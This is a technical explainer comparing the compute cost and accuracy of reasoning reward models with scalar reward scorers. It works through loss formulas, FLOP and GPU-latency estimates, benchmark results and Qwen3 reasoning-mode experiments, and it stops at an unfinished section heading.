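# What reasoning reward models cost, and what accuracy they buy compared with scalar scorers

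## Scalar scorers and reasoning reward models

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers, and the language model learns from the results. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that makes a language model follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, and each answer is called a rollout. The reward model evaluates the rollouts, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a high reward more likely.

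A learned judge is necessary because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and human raters cannot keep up with the number of answers that training produces. In some fields a simple program can judge answers instead, for instance by comparing the answer to a math problem with an answer key. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) points out that this restricts training to questions with checkable answers. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

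Training calls the reward model at least once for every rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, drawing on about 144,000 questions and sampling 64 answers to each question used. One full pass through a set of that size would require about 9.2 million scores.

### The scalar scorer

The most common kind of reward model is the scalar scorer, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Engineers build it from an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on all the text up to that point. The model's output layer normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. To build a scalar scorer, engineers replace this output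 layer with a small "head" that has a single output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The scorer takes in the prompt x and the answer y together and returns the reward r(x, y) after one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. A scalar scorer trained to predict whether an answer is correct, rather than which answer people prefer, is also called a discriminative verifier.

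The training data consist of pairs: a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w (the winner) and a rejected answer y_l (the loser). The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength and treats each observed preference as a noisy sign of which item is stronger. If the strength of an answer is e^r, then the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

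L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over all the pairs.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that a scalar scorer with 8 billion parameters gave to three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it received 4.48. The second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement", and it received 4.47. The third repeats the mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it received 4.66. The table applies the formula to these scores and, for contrast, to an invented pair in which the correct answer leads by 2 points.

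| Comparison | Score difference | Probability given to the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (4.48) against short wrong answer (4.47) | 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.688 |
| Correct (4.48) against longer wrong answer (4.66) | −0.18 | 45.5% | 0.787 |
| Invented pair, correct answer well ahead | 2.00 | 88.1% | 0.127 |

Giving each response a probability of 0.5 yields a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so this scorer does barely better than chance on the first pair and worse than chance on the second. The loss also determines how strongly each pair affects the scorer during training. The size of its gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability in the third column, which is 0.545 for the pair the scorer gets wrong and 0.119 for the invented pair.

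Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing in the table. A reward of 4.48 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### The reasoning reward model

A reasoning reward model keeps the output layer of the language model and uses it to write. It reads the prompt and one or two answers, produces an analysis of T tokens, and then gives its verdict, which may be a grade or the letter of the better answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, express this as a product of probabilities. For an input x (here the prompt together with both answers), an analysis w₁ … w_T and a verdict v,

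P(w₁ … w_T, v | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(w_T | x, w₁ … w_T₋₁) · P(v | x, w₁ … w_T).

The last factor shows why the judge writes an analysis. The verdict depends on what the judge has written as well as on the two answers, so a worked solution or a list of errors can change it. In the other factors, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one after another, and a judgment takes more time and compute as T grows.

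Much of the literature uses the broader term "generative reward models", which covers any model that gives its judgment as text, even a general chatbot asked to compare two answers. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Their own RM-R1 models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, are typical of this narrower group.

Under its standard instructions, RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria with a justification, and compares the answers on each criterion. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question was about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A listed eleven symptoms without comment,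 while chatbot B explained seven. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then identified some items on A's list, such as vision loss, as not typical of the disease, and chose B.

A judge's written analysis can still be careless. Chen and colleagues gave the same question to a judge trained only by reinforcement learning. It also wrote a rubric, but the rubric listed relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity and omitted accuracy. The judge praised the wide range of A's list and chose A. RM-R1 had first been trained to imitate about 8,700 analyses written by stronger models. During its reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 when it did not. The quality of the analysis affected that reward only through the verdict.

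The length of these analyses varies with the model and the task. Zhu and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek reasoning model averages roughly 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. This version receives shorter instructions, without the rubric steps, because its base model has already learned to reason at length.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

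Judges also differ in whether they score one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose the better of two (pairwise). A scalar scorer is pointwise by design, even though it is trained on pairs. Reasoning reward models can be either, but RM-R1 and the models in *Reward Reasoning Model* are pairwise.

Reading two answers side by side makes it easier to spot a one-word difference between them. But the verdict may depend on which answer comes first, an error that a pointwise scorer cannot make. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 language models to compare pairs of answers on qualities such as clarity and correctness, always in both orders. It had to exclude two of the models from part of its analysis because of severe position bias. Judging every pair in both orders exposes this bias but takes twice the compute.

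The single-token verdict is a method between the scalar scorer and the reasoning reward model. A language model reads both answers and immediately responds with A or B. It does not need to write more, because the probabilities it assigns to the two letters already show its preference. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.2, the odds are 3.5 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of about 78%. Applying the sigmoid function to log P(A) − log P(B) gives the same figure, so this difference plays the same role as the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues use its absolute value to measure the judge's confidence, and call the version of their model that stops after this verdict CAMEL-Fast.

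A judge that gives a single-token verdict has the same pairwise input and output layer as a reasoning judge, but like a scalar scorer it writes no analysis. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes such a judge, called DirectJudge, which has the same base model and training data as the paper's reasoning judge but learned to give its judgment directly. Comparing these two comes much closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing a reasoning judge with a scalar scorer that someone else trained on other data.

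### Rewards for a group of rollouts

Many current training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of rollouts, and the reward model scores every one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the group average, but this requires several rollouts per prompt, often far more than other methods use, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

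This procedure suits scalar scorers well because subtracting the average removes any constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. It also magnifies their mistakes. Suppose the three answers about Schrödinger's cat formed one group. Their average score is 4.54 and their standard deviation is 0.087, so the normalised rewards are −0.65 for the correct answer, −0.76 for the short wrong one and +1.41 for the longer wrong one. The scorer only slightly preferred the longer answer to the correct one, by 54.5% to 45.5%, but after normalisation their rewards differ by two standard deviations. Training on this group would teach the policy to write the longer wrong answer, and would discourage the correct answer almost as strongly as the short wrong one.

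Pairwise verdicts need an extra step, because GRPO requires a number for each rollout and a pairwise judge only names winners. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes two ways of organising the comparisons:

- In a round-robin, every answer meets every other, and the Elo system familiar from chess converts wins and losses into ratings. A group of 64 rollouts requires 2,016 comparisons, although a sample of the pairings can stand in for the full set.
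- In a knockout tournament, only winners advance. The same 64 rollouts need 63 comparisons in six successive rounds, but the result is a single best answer rather than a rating for each.

The researchers used Elo ratings to train a policy and the knockout to pick the best of several finished answers. A scalar scorer would need 64 forward passes to score the same group, without generating any analysis.

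### Three benchmarks

Most comparisons of scalar scorers and reasoning reward models rely on three public tests. Each test gives the model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often the model prefers the better one, so guessing scores 50%.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 such pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. Reasoning pairs make up almost half of the set, and most of them contrast correct code with buggy code. Many of the chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a judge can often pick the better answer by recognising the more polished style.

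RM-Bench is designed to prevent that. It covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and GPT-4o wrote both the better and the worse answer in every category except safety. Liu and colleagues produced each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one. In the "hard" comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The scalar scorer that led their overall ranking in 2024 got 46.6% of these right, which is below chance.

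*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark includes only questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Language-model judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A scalar scorer's verdict does not depend on the order, because it scores each answer separately.

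Scores have risen a good deal since these tests appeared. In 2024, GPT-4o did slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that CAMEL-Reflection scored 71.6% on JudgeBench and 84.2% on RM-Bench. CAMEL-Reflection is the version of their 14-billion-parameter judge that always writes an analysis before its final verdict.

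## What one judgment costs in computation, time and memory

Writing an analysis can add much more to a reasoning judge's running time than to its arithmetic. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens may need only 1.25 times as much arithmetic as a scalar scorer of the same size, but take 50 times as long. Both figures follow from how a graphics processor (GPU) runs a language model.

### The arithmetic

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices that the model multiplies with each token's hidden state. Each of these parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOPs per token. A model with 8 billion parameters (8B) therefore needs about 16 billion FLOPs for each token it reads or writes.

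This rule leaves out attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give a fuller count. In their formulas, d is the length of the hidden state, m the width of the feed-forward block in each layer, V the size of the vocabulary, and T_in and T_out the numbers of input and output tokens:

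- The weight matrices take 8d² + 4dm FLOPs per token in each layer. This is the 2P rule applied to one layer.
- Attention over the input takes 4d · T_in(T_in + 1)/2 FLOPs per layer. It grows with the square of the length because every token looks back at all earlier ones.
- Attention during writing takes 4d · (T_in · T_out + T_out(T_out − 1)/2) FLOPs per layer.
- The output layer takes 2dV FLOPs for each token written. A scalar scorer has V = 1 and uses this layer once, so its cost is negligible.

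In a typical 8B model, with d = 4,096 and 32 layers, attention adds about 3% to the cost of a token that has 1,000 tokens before it. It doubles the cost only at around 30,000 tokens. For judgments of ordinary length, the simple rule is therefore close enough:

scalar scorer: 2 · P_scalar · input_scalar

reasoning reward model: 2 · P_reasoning · (input_reasoning + T)

Here T is the length of the written analysis. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even size, at which a larger scalar scorer uses as much arithmetic as the reasoning judge:

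P_scalar / P_reasoning = (input_reasoning + T) / input_scalar

Suppose that a prompt and each of two answers have 500 tokens, that both models have 8B parameters, and that the judge writes 1,000 tokens. The scorer reads the prompt twice, once with each answer, so it processes 2,000 tokens and uses 32 trillion FLOPs. A pairwise judge reads the prompt once with both answers and then writes its analysis, so it processes 2,500 tokens and uses 40 trillion FLOPs. The judge therefore needs 1.25 times as much computation as the scorer, or about 1.3 times with attention and the output layer included. If both models score one answer at a time, the scorer processes 1,000 tokens per answer and the judge 2,000, so the judge needs twice as much computation.

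The table shows how large a scalar scorer could be for the arithmetic of an 8B judge, using the same prompt and answers.

| Tokens the 8B judge writes | Break-even scorer, pairwise judge | Break-even scorer, pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6B | 8B |
| 1,000 | 10B | 16B |
| 4,000 | 22B | 40B |
| 16,000 | 70B | 136B |

An 8B judge would thus have to write 16,000 tokens per pair to use as much computation as a 70B scorer. Attention, which the table ignores, would add nearly 30% to the judge's computation in the last row. The figures also assume that the judge compares one pair once. Judging the pair in both orders raises the ratio at 1,000 tokens from 1.25 to 2.5. A round-robin among 64 rollouts raises it much further, because the judge processes about 5 million tokens over 2,016 comparisons, while a scalar scorer reads 64,000.

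*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimated FLOPs for small Qwen 3 models acting as pairwise judges on RewardBench, with reasoning switched on and off. For the 1.7B and 4B models, reasoning multiplied the FLOPs by 1.3 to 2.9, depending on the category. The formula gives 1.67, within that range, when the 8B judge in the example above is compared with its own single-token verdict. The match is only approximate, because the paper's breakdown lists identical input FLOPs for all three model sizes it tested, which cannot be right.

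Jayarao and colleagues also tried putting seven solved examples into the prompt instead of letting the model reason. This multiplied the FLOPs by 7 to 9, far more than reasoning did. A model uses about as many FLOPs to read a token as to write one, so a long prompt takes about as much computation as an analysis of the same length, but much less time.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

A GPU keeps the model's weights in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units to use them. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. An 8B model stored at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes (GB).

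The model processes all its input tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. The GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. An H100 running at a third of its peak rate takes about 0.1 seconds to do the scalar scorer's 32 trillion FLOPs.

The judge cannot write, or decode, its tokens in parallel this way, because each token depends on the one before it. For every new token, the GPU must fetch all 16 GB of weights again, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time. Writing a thousand-token analysis takes 4.8 seconds, or 98% of the judge's time, though it uses only 40% of the judge's FLOPs. Reading the input adds 0.07 seconds, so the judgment takes 4.9 seconds, about 50 times as long as the scorer's.

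Montgomery and colleagues also note that FLOP counts don't capture the demand on memory bandwidth. Their 32B judge used 76 times the FLOPs of their 1.5B scorer, but took more than 2,000 times as long when it checked every answer twice.

### Batching and memory

The factor of 50 applies to a GPU that handles one judgment at a time. A GPU that writes several analyses at once can fetch the weights once per step and use them to produce a token for every analysis in the batch. Memory limits the batch size, because the model stores key and value vectors for every token it has processed to avoid recomputing them at each step. This key-value cache takes up about 0.13 MB per token in an 8B model of the Llama 3 type, or 0.33 GB for a finished judgment of 2,500 tokens. The weights leave 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB free, so fewer than 200 such judgments fit at once.

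The GPU also has to read the cache at every step. With about 60 judgments in progress, the caches together are as large as the weights, so each step takes twice as long as for a single judgment. The table gives estimates for the worked example, assuming the GPU reads memory at full speed and does arithmetic at a third of its peak.

| Judgments in the batch | Time until the batch finishes | GPU time per judgment | Ratio to the scalar scorer |
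|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 s | 4.9 s | 51 |
| 8 | 6.0 s | 0.75 s | 7.7 |
| 64 | 14 s | 0.23 s | 2.3 |
| 160 | 29 s | 0.18 s | 1.9 |

Large batches therefore bring the ratio in GPU time most of the way down to the ratio in FLOPs, but each judgment takes longer to return. From the first row to the last, throughput (judgments completed per second) rises 27-fold and latency (the wait for a result) rises 6-fold. The scalar scorer gains little from batching because 2,000 input tokens already keep the arithmetic units busy. It also needs no cache once it has returned its score.

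When several inputs begin with the same text, prefix caching lets the server store the keys and values for that text and reuse them instead of recomputing them. If 64 answers of 500 tokens each share a 500-token prompt, a scalar scorer processes 32,500 tokens instead of 64,000. A pointwise judge that also writes 1,000 tokens per answer processes 96,500 instead of 128,000. Each saves 31,500 tokens, which is about half of the scorer's work but only about a quarter of the judge's, so the ratio of judge to scorer FLOPs rises from 2 to about 3.

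*OpenRubrics* (2025) splits judging between two 8B models, one that writes a rubric and one that applies it. The same rubric can be reused for many examples, which saves large scoring jobs the time of writing a new one for each.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, the ones that token uses. A model with 30B parameters of which 3B are active needs about 6 billion FLOPs per token. If it works on one judgment at a time, the GPU fetches only 6 GB of weights per token, and the model can write 1,000 tokens in about 1.8 seconds, faster than the ordinary 8B model. In a large batch, however, different tokens use different experts, so the GPU fetches most of the model's 60 GB of weights at each step. All 60 GB must also stay in memory, which leaves much less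 room for key-value caches on an 80 GB card. The design reduces the arithmetic for both scorers and judges, but a judge gets the full benefit only with very large batches, usually spread over several GPUs.

### Measured ratios

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, collects five cost comparisons from three papers, with ratios from about 5 to about 1,100. Two come from *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) and one from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The other two compare CAMEL-Fast, the single-token judge of Zhu and colleagues, with RM-R1.

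| Original paper | Model that writes no analysis | Generative judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Reward Model*, public data | 18.7 s per 1,000 samples | 92.5 s per 1,000 samples | 4.95 |
| *Structural Reward Model*, industrial data | 21.3 s per 1,000 samples | 106.1 s per 1,000 samples | 4.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | under 0.1 s per task | over 10 s per task | over 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues, RewardBench | 1 output token | about 900 output tokens | about 900 |
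| Zhu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 1 output token | about 1,100 output tokens | about 1,100 |

The factor of 5 is the lowest, and the survey describes the setting as relatively controlled. But the survey's table gives no model sizes, hardware or batch sizes for these rows. At 92.5 seconds per 1,000 samples, each judgment takes 0.0925 seconds. An 8B model judging one sample at a time on an H100 could write only about 19 tokens in that time. This suggests that the generative judge worked in batches, wrote very little, or was much smaller than 8B. If it worked in batches, a factor of 5 would fit the estimates above, which give that factor at a batch size between 8 and 64.

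Wang and colleagues compare a 70B model with a slower 32B reasoning judge. The 70B model has no scalar head. It takes one answer and a principle, such as "accuracy of information", and outputs a single token, yes or no. Wang's team trained the reasoning judge on the best of the data sets they had tried on the 70B model. The survey's entry of "thousands of tokens" comes from a remark about two judges built by other researchers, with 8B and 14B parameters.

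Wang and colleagues describe reasoning judges as roughly 100 times slower and more compute-intensive. The difference in speed is plausible, but the difference in compute does not hold for FLOPs. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the 32B judge writes 3,000, the judge uses 1.8 times the FLOPs of the 70B model. It would have to write more than 200,000 tokens to use 100 times as many.

The two largest ratios count only output tokens, so they are a poor measure of total computation, which also includes reading the input. CAMEL-Fast has 14B parameters, and the version of RM-R1 in this comparison has 32B. Both were trained on the same three preference datasets but started from different base models. For a 1,500-token input and a 900-token analysis, the FLOP ratio is about 3.7. The difference in size contributes a factor of 2.3, and the written analysis contributes a factor of 1.6.

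A comparison by Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, which the survey's table does not include, comes closer to holding size equal. They timed several reward models on two H100s:

| Model | Type | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar scorer | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar scorer | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7B | reasoning judge | 5.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | reasoning judge | 10.3 |
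| BR-RM, 8B | reasoning judge, two rounds | 9.5 |
| BR-RM, 14B | reasoning judge, two rounds | 15.9 |

The 7B judge takes 5.1 seconds, 340 times as long as the 7B scalar scorer. The two differ in base model and training data, but that should matter little for speed. The judge's time is close to the estimate for an 8B judge writing 1,000 tokens on its own. The scalar scorer is faster than the estimate of 0.1 seconds, which a second GPU and shorter inputs could explain. The 70B scorer has ten times the parameters of the 7B judge but takes only a twentieth of the time.

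BR-RM, a judge developed by Jiao and colleagues, works in two rounds. It first selects a few criteria and notes possible problems, then examines the answers again with those in mind. The 8B version takes almost as long as the 32B RM-R1, so a smaller judge is not necessarily much faster. The table does not list how many tokens each model wrote, so readers can't separate the effect of model size from that of output length.

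Measured time also depends on how researchers run the same kind of judge. *OpenRubrics* reports the time for 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The 7B and 14B RM-R1 models took 171 to 382 seconds, or 1.7 to 3.8 seconds per prompt, which is less than the 5.1 seconds that Jiao and colleagues measured for a 7B version. The system with separate rubric and judging models took 1.3 seconds per prompt.

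### What each unit leaves out

The ratio can thus depend more on the choice of unit than on the choice of model. The next table expresses the same worked example in six ways, comparing an 8B pairwise judge that writes 1,000 tokens with an 8B scalar scorer. All entries are estimates.

| Unit | Scalar scorer | Reasoning judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 32 trillion | 40 trillion | 1.25 |
| Output tokens | none | 1,000 | undefined |
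| Seconds on an H100, one judgment at a time | 0.1 | 4.9 | about 50 |
| Seconds on an H20, one judgment at a time | 0.65 | 4.5 | 7 |
| H100-hours per million judgments, batches of 64 | 27 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Dollars per million judgments, at token prices for Qwen3-32B | 36 | 99 | 2.75 |

FLOP counts do not depend on hardware or software, but they leave out the time a GPU spends waiting for memory. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) plots accuracy against billions of FLOPs per token and finds that its small scorers cut inference compute by two orders of magnitude. FLOPs per token works for comparing scalar scorers, which all read the same text, but it is misleading for comparing them with reasoning judges. A judge and a scorer of equal size would get the same figure, however long the judge's analysis was.

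Output tokens are easy to count, and the count does not depend on hardware. But it leaves out the input and model size, so 1,000 tokens from a 7B judge count the same as 1,000 from a 70B one.

Time in seconds shows how long a user or a training run has to wait, but it means little without the hardware and batch size. GPU-hours add up the time on all the GPUs, so they account for a model that needs several, but not for the type of GPU. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on reward models for images and text, reports averages of 0.273 and 0.218 GPU-hours for two 7B scalar scorers over five runs of a full benchmark on an Nvidia H20. The H20 reads memory slightly faster than the H100 but has only about a seventh of its arithmetic speed. Switching from an H100 to an H20 therefore slows down a scalar scorer far more than a reasoning judge, which lowers the ratio in the worked example from 50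 to 7.

Token prices already reflect the higher cost of writing. Wang and colleagues list prices from September 2025 at which output tokens cost four to five times as much as input tokens. For Qwen3-32B, a million tokens cost 1.8 cents to read and 7.2 cents to write. At those prices, a reasoning judgment costs 2.75 times as much as a scalar one, if the scalar scorer is billed only at the input price. With output at five times the input price, the ratio would be 3.25. Prices also depend on what the seller can charge. On the same list, a million output tokens from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $15, about 200 times the price for Qwen3-32B, so the difference in price between two judges can't be used to work out how much hardware each one needs.

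## How much accuracy reasoning buys in the same model

Ranking judges by accuracy divided by FLOPs favors small, poor judges, because the ratio includes the 50 percentage points of accuracy that random guessing gets on a benchmark of answer pairs. Random guessing would rank first, since it uses no computation and its ratio is therefore infinite.

A more useful quantity is the marginal gain, the number of extra correct verdicts per extra FLOP when one judge replaces another. If two judges have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and cost C₁ and C₂ per comparison, the marginal gain is

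(a₂ − a₁) / (C₂ − C₁).

The table applies both measures to three invented judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Trillion FLOPs per comparison | Accuracy points per trillion FLOPs | Extra correct verdicts per quadrillion extra FLOPs, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 | 7.0 | – |
| B | 74% | 20 | 3.7 | 4 |
| C | 86% | 30 | 2.9 | 8 |

Accuracy per FLOP ranks B above C, but moving from A to C adds twice as many correct verdicts per extra FLOP as moving from A to B. Subtracting 50 points from every accuracy before dividing by FLOPs would only make B and C tie. Anyone who can run both A and C has no reason to use B. Sending a random half of the comparisons to A and the rest to C uses 20 trillion FLOPs on average, the same as B, and gets 78% right instead of B's 74%.

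A judge or mixture of judges is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no alternative is more accurate at the same cost. A and C are on the frontier, and B is below it.

The marginal gain also depends on the starting judge and the mix of test questions. It treats all percentage points alike, although going from 90% to 95% halves the errors and going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Calculating it also requires a measure of actual cost. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that the combined parameter count of policy and judge is not a compute budget, especially when the judge writes out its reasoning. A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better policy either, which is why *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains policies with judges at three levels of reasoning effort.

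### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

A Qwen3 model uses the same weights with reasoning on or off, so differences in size or training data can't explain a gap in accuracy between the two modes. Jayarao and colleagues gave both modes the same prompts and showed them every RewardBench pair in both orders. The figures below are averages over the four RewardBench categories.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points | FLOPs, relative to no reasoning |
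|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 10.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 10.6 | 1.8 |

The paper's summary, a gain of about 10 points of accuracy for less than twice the FLOPs, holds for the two larger models but not for the smallest. Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model scored below 50% on the trick questions of the Chat Hard category and on safety. It also failed to give its verdict in the required format in 4% to 14% of cases, which may explain part of the shortfall.

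The averages hide large differences between categories. For the 4B model, reasoning added 1 point on ordinary chat for 47% more FLOPs, and 3.5 points on safety for 50% more. On Chat Hard it added 19 points for 87% more FLOPs, or about ten times as many points per percent of extra FLOPs as on ordinary chat. It also added 19 points in the reasoning category, but the judge wrote much more there and used 145% more FLOPs.

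On Chat Hard, reasoning corrected the 4B model's verdict in 22.5% of cases and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 4%. The model also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 83% to 91%.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the non-reasoning mode in other ways. The last column of the next table shows the gain divided by the extra computation, measured in multiples of the FLOPs used for one plain judgment.

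| Qwen3 4B as judge | Accuracy | Relative FLOPs | Points gained per extra unit of FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no reasoning | 79.1% | 1.00 | – |
| With a rubric for the question type | 84.0% | 1.28 | 18 |
| With a reference answer | 85.3% | 1.42 | 15 |
| With reasoning | 89.7% | 1.82 | 13 |
| Three verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.00 | 0.4 |
| With seven solved examples | 83.6% | 8.16 | 0.6 |

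The seven examples used the most compute but brought less than half the gain of reasoning. Rubrics and reference answers appear to improve accuracy more per FLOP, but the table leaves out the help that both received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote the reference answers. The researchers prepared a separate rubric for each RewardBench subset, and some of the safety rubrics specified that the correct behaviour was to refuse. With these rubrics, the 4B model reached 95% on safety, compared with 88% with reasoning, but a judge used in training would first have to determine whether a request should be refused.

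### Counting tokens instead of FLOPs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free* and reported much higher compute use, measured by the number of tokens the judge generates. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The last column of the table gives their ratios as estimated FLOPs.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points | Generated tokens, relative | Total FLOPs, relative (estimate) |
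|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

For the 4B model, one paper gives a compute ratio of 1.8, measured in FLOPs, and the other gives 6.3, measured in generated tokens. Most of the difference arises because the FLOP count includes reading the input, which takes the same compute with or without reasoning and so pulls the ratio towards 1.

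The FLOP breakdown in Jayarao and colleagues' paper allows a rough conversion from output tokens to total FLOPs. Writing output accounts for 16% to 23% of the FLOPs their 4B judge uses without reasoning. If the share is 20%, writing 6.3 times as many tokens raises the total to 0.8 + 0.2 × 6.3, or about 2.1 times the original. Reasoning multiplied the judge's output FLOPs by 3.6 to 7.3, depending on the category, a range that includes 6.3.

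For the 1.7B model, the denominator explains only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' judge produced 19 times as much text with reasoning, while output FLOPs in the earlier study rose 2.7 to 9.2 times. JudgeBench's harder questions could be one reason, because a small model may produce long outputs when it cannot solve a problem.

Neither study used a single-token verdict as its baseline. Zhang and colleagues' non-reasoning prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so their figures measure what long reasoning adds to brief reasoning.

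The ratio of tokens used with reasoning to tokens used without it also varies with the material, even for one model. The 4B judge used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, and 11.2 times as many on the synthetic instructions of Magpie Ultra. The spread between models is wider. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) measured the light reasoning modes of five large models on 100 moral dilemmas and found averages from 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The task was not comparing answers, but an 80-fold spread is reason enough not to apply one model family's token ratio to another.

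### Whether larger models gain less

Zhang and colleagues report that the headroom, the accuracy that could be gained by always picking the better mode when the verdicts with and without reasoning disagree, shrinks as models grow. Larger models get more verdicts right without reasoning, so there are fewer errors for reasoning to correct.

That finding does not mean that reasoning becomes less effective as models grow. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the gain falls from 8.3 points at 1.7B to 4.5 at 4B, then rises to 5.7 at 8B. In the RewardBench study, it stays at about 10 points from 0.6B to 4B. The share of errors removed is a fairer measure, since a judge that is already 82% accurate can gain at most 18 points. Reasoning removed 28%, 25% and 32% of errors in Zhang and colleagues' 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, and 21%, 32% and 51% in the RewardBench study's three models, from smallest to largest.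 On this evidence, reasoning is at least as effective in an 8B judge as in a 1.7B one, but both studies tested only models much smaller than the largest ones.

The gain was larger in a test outside the Qwen3 family. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.3%, and a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.9% while generating 4.1 times as many tokens. The two judges have different weights, so some of the 12.6 points may come from the additional training.

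### Which verdicts change

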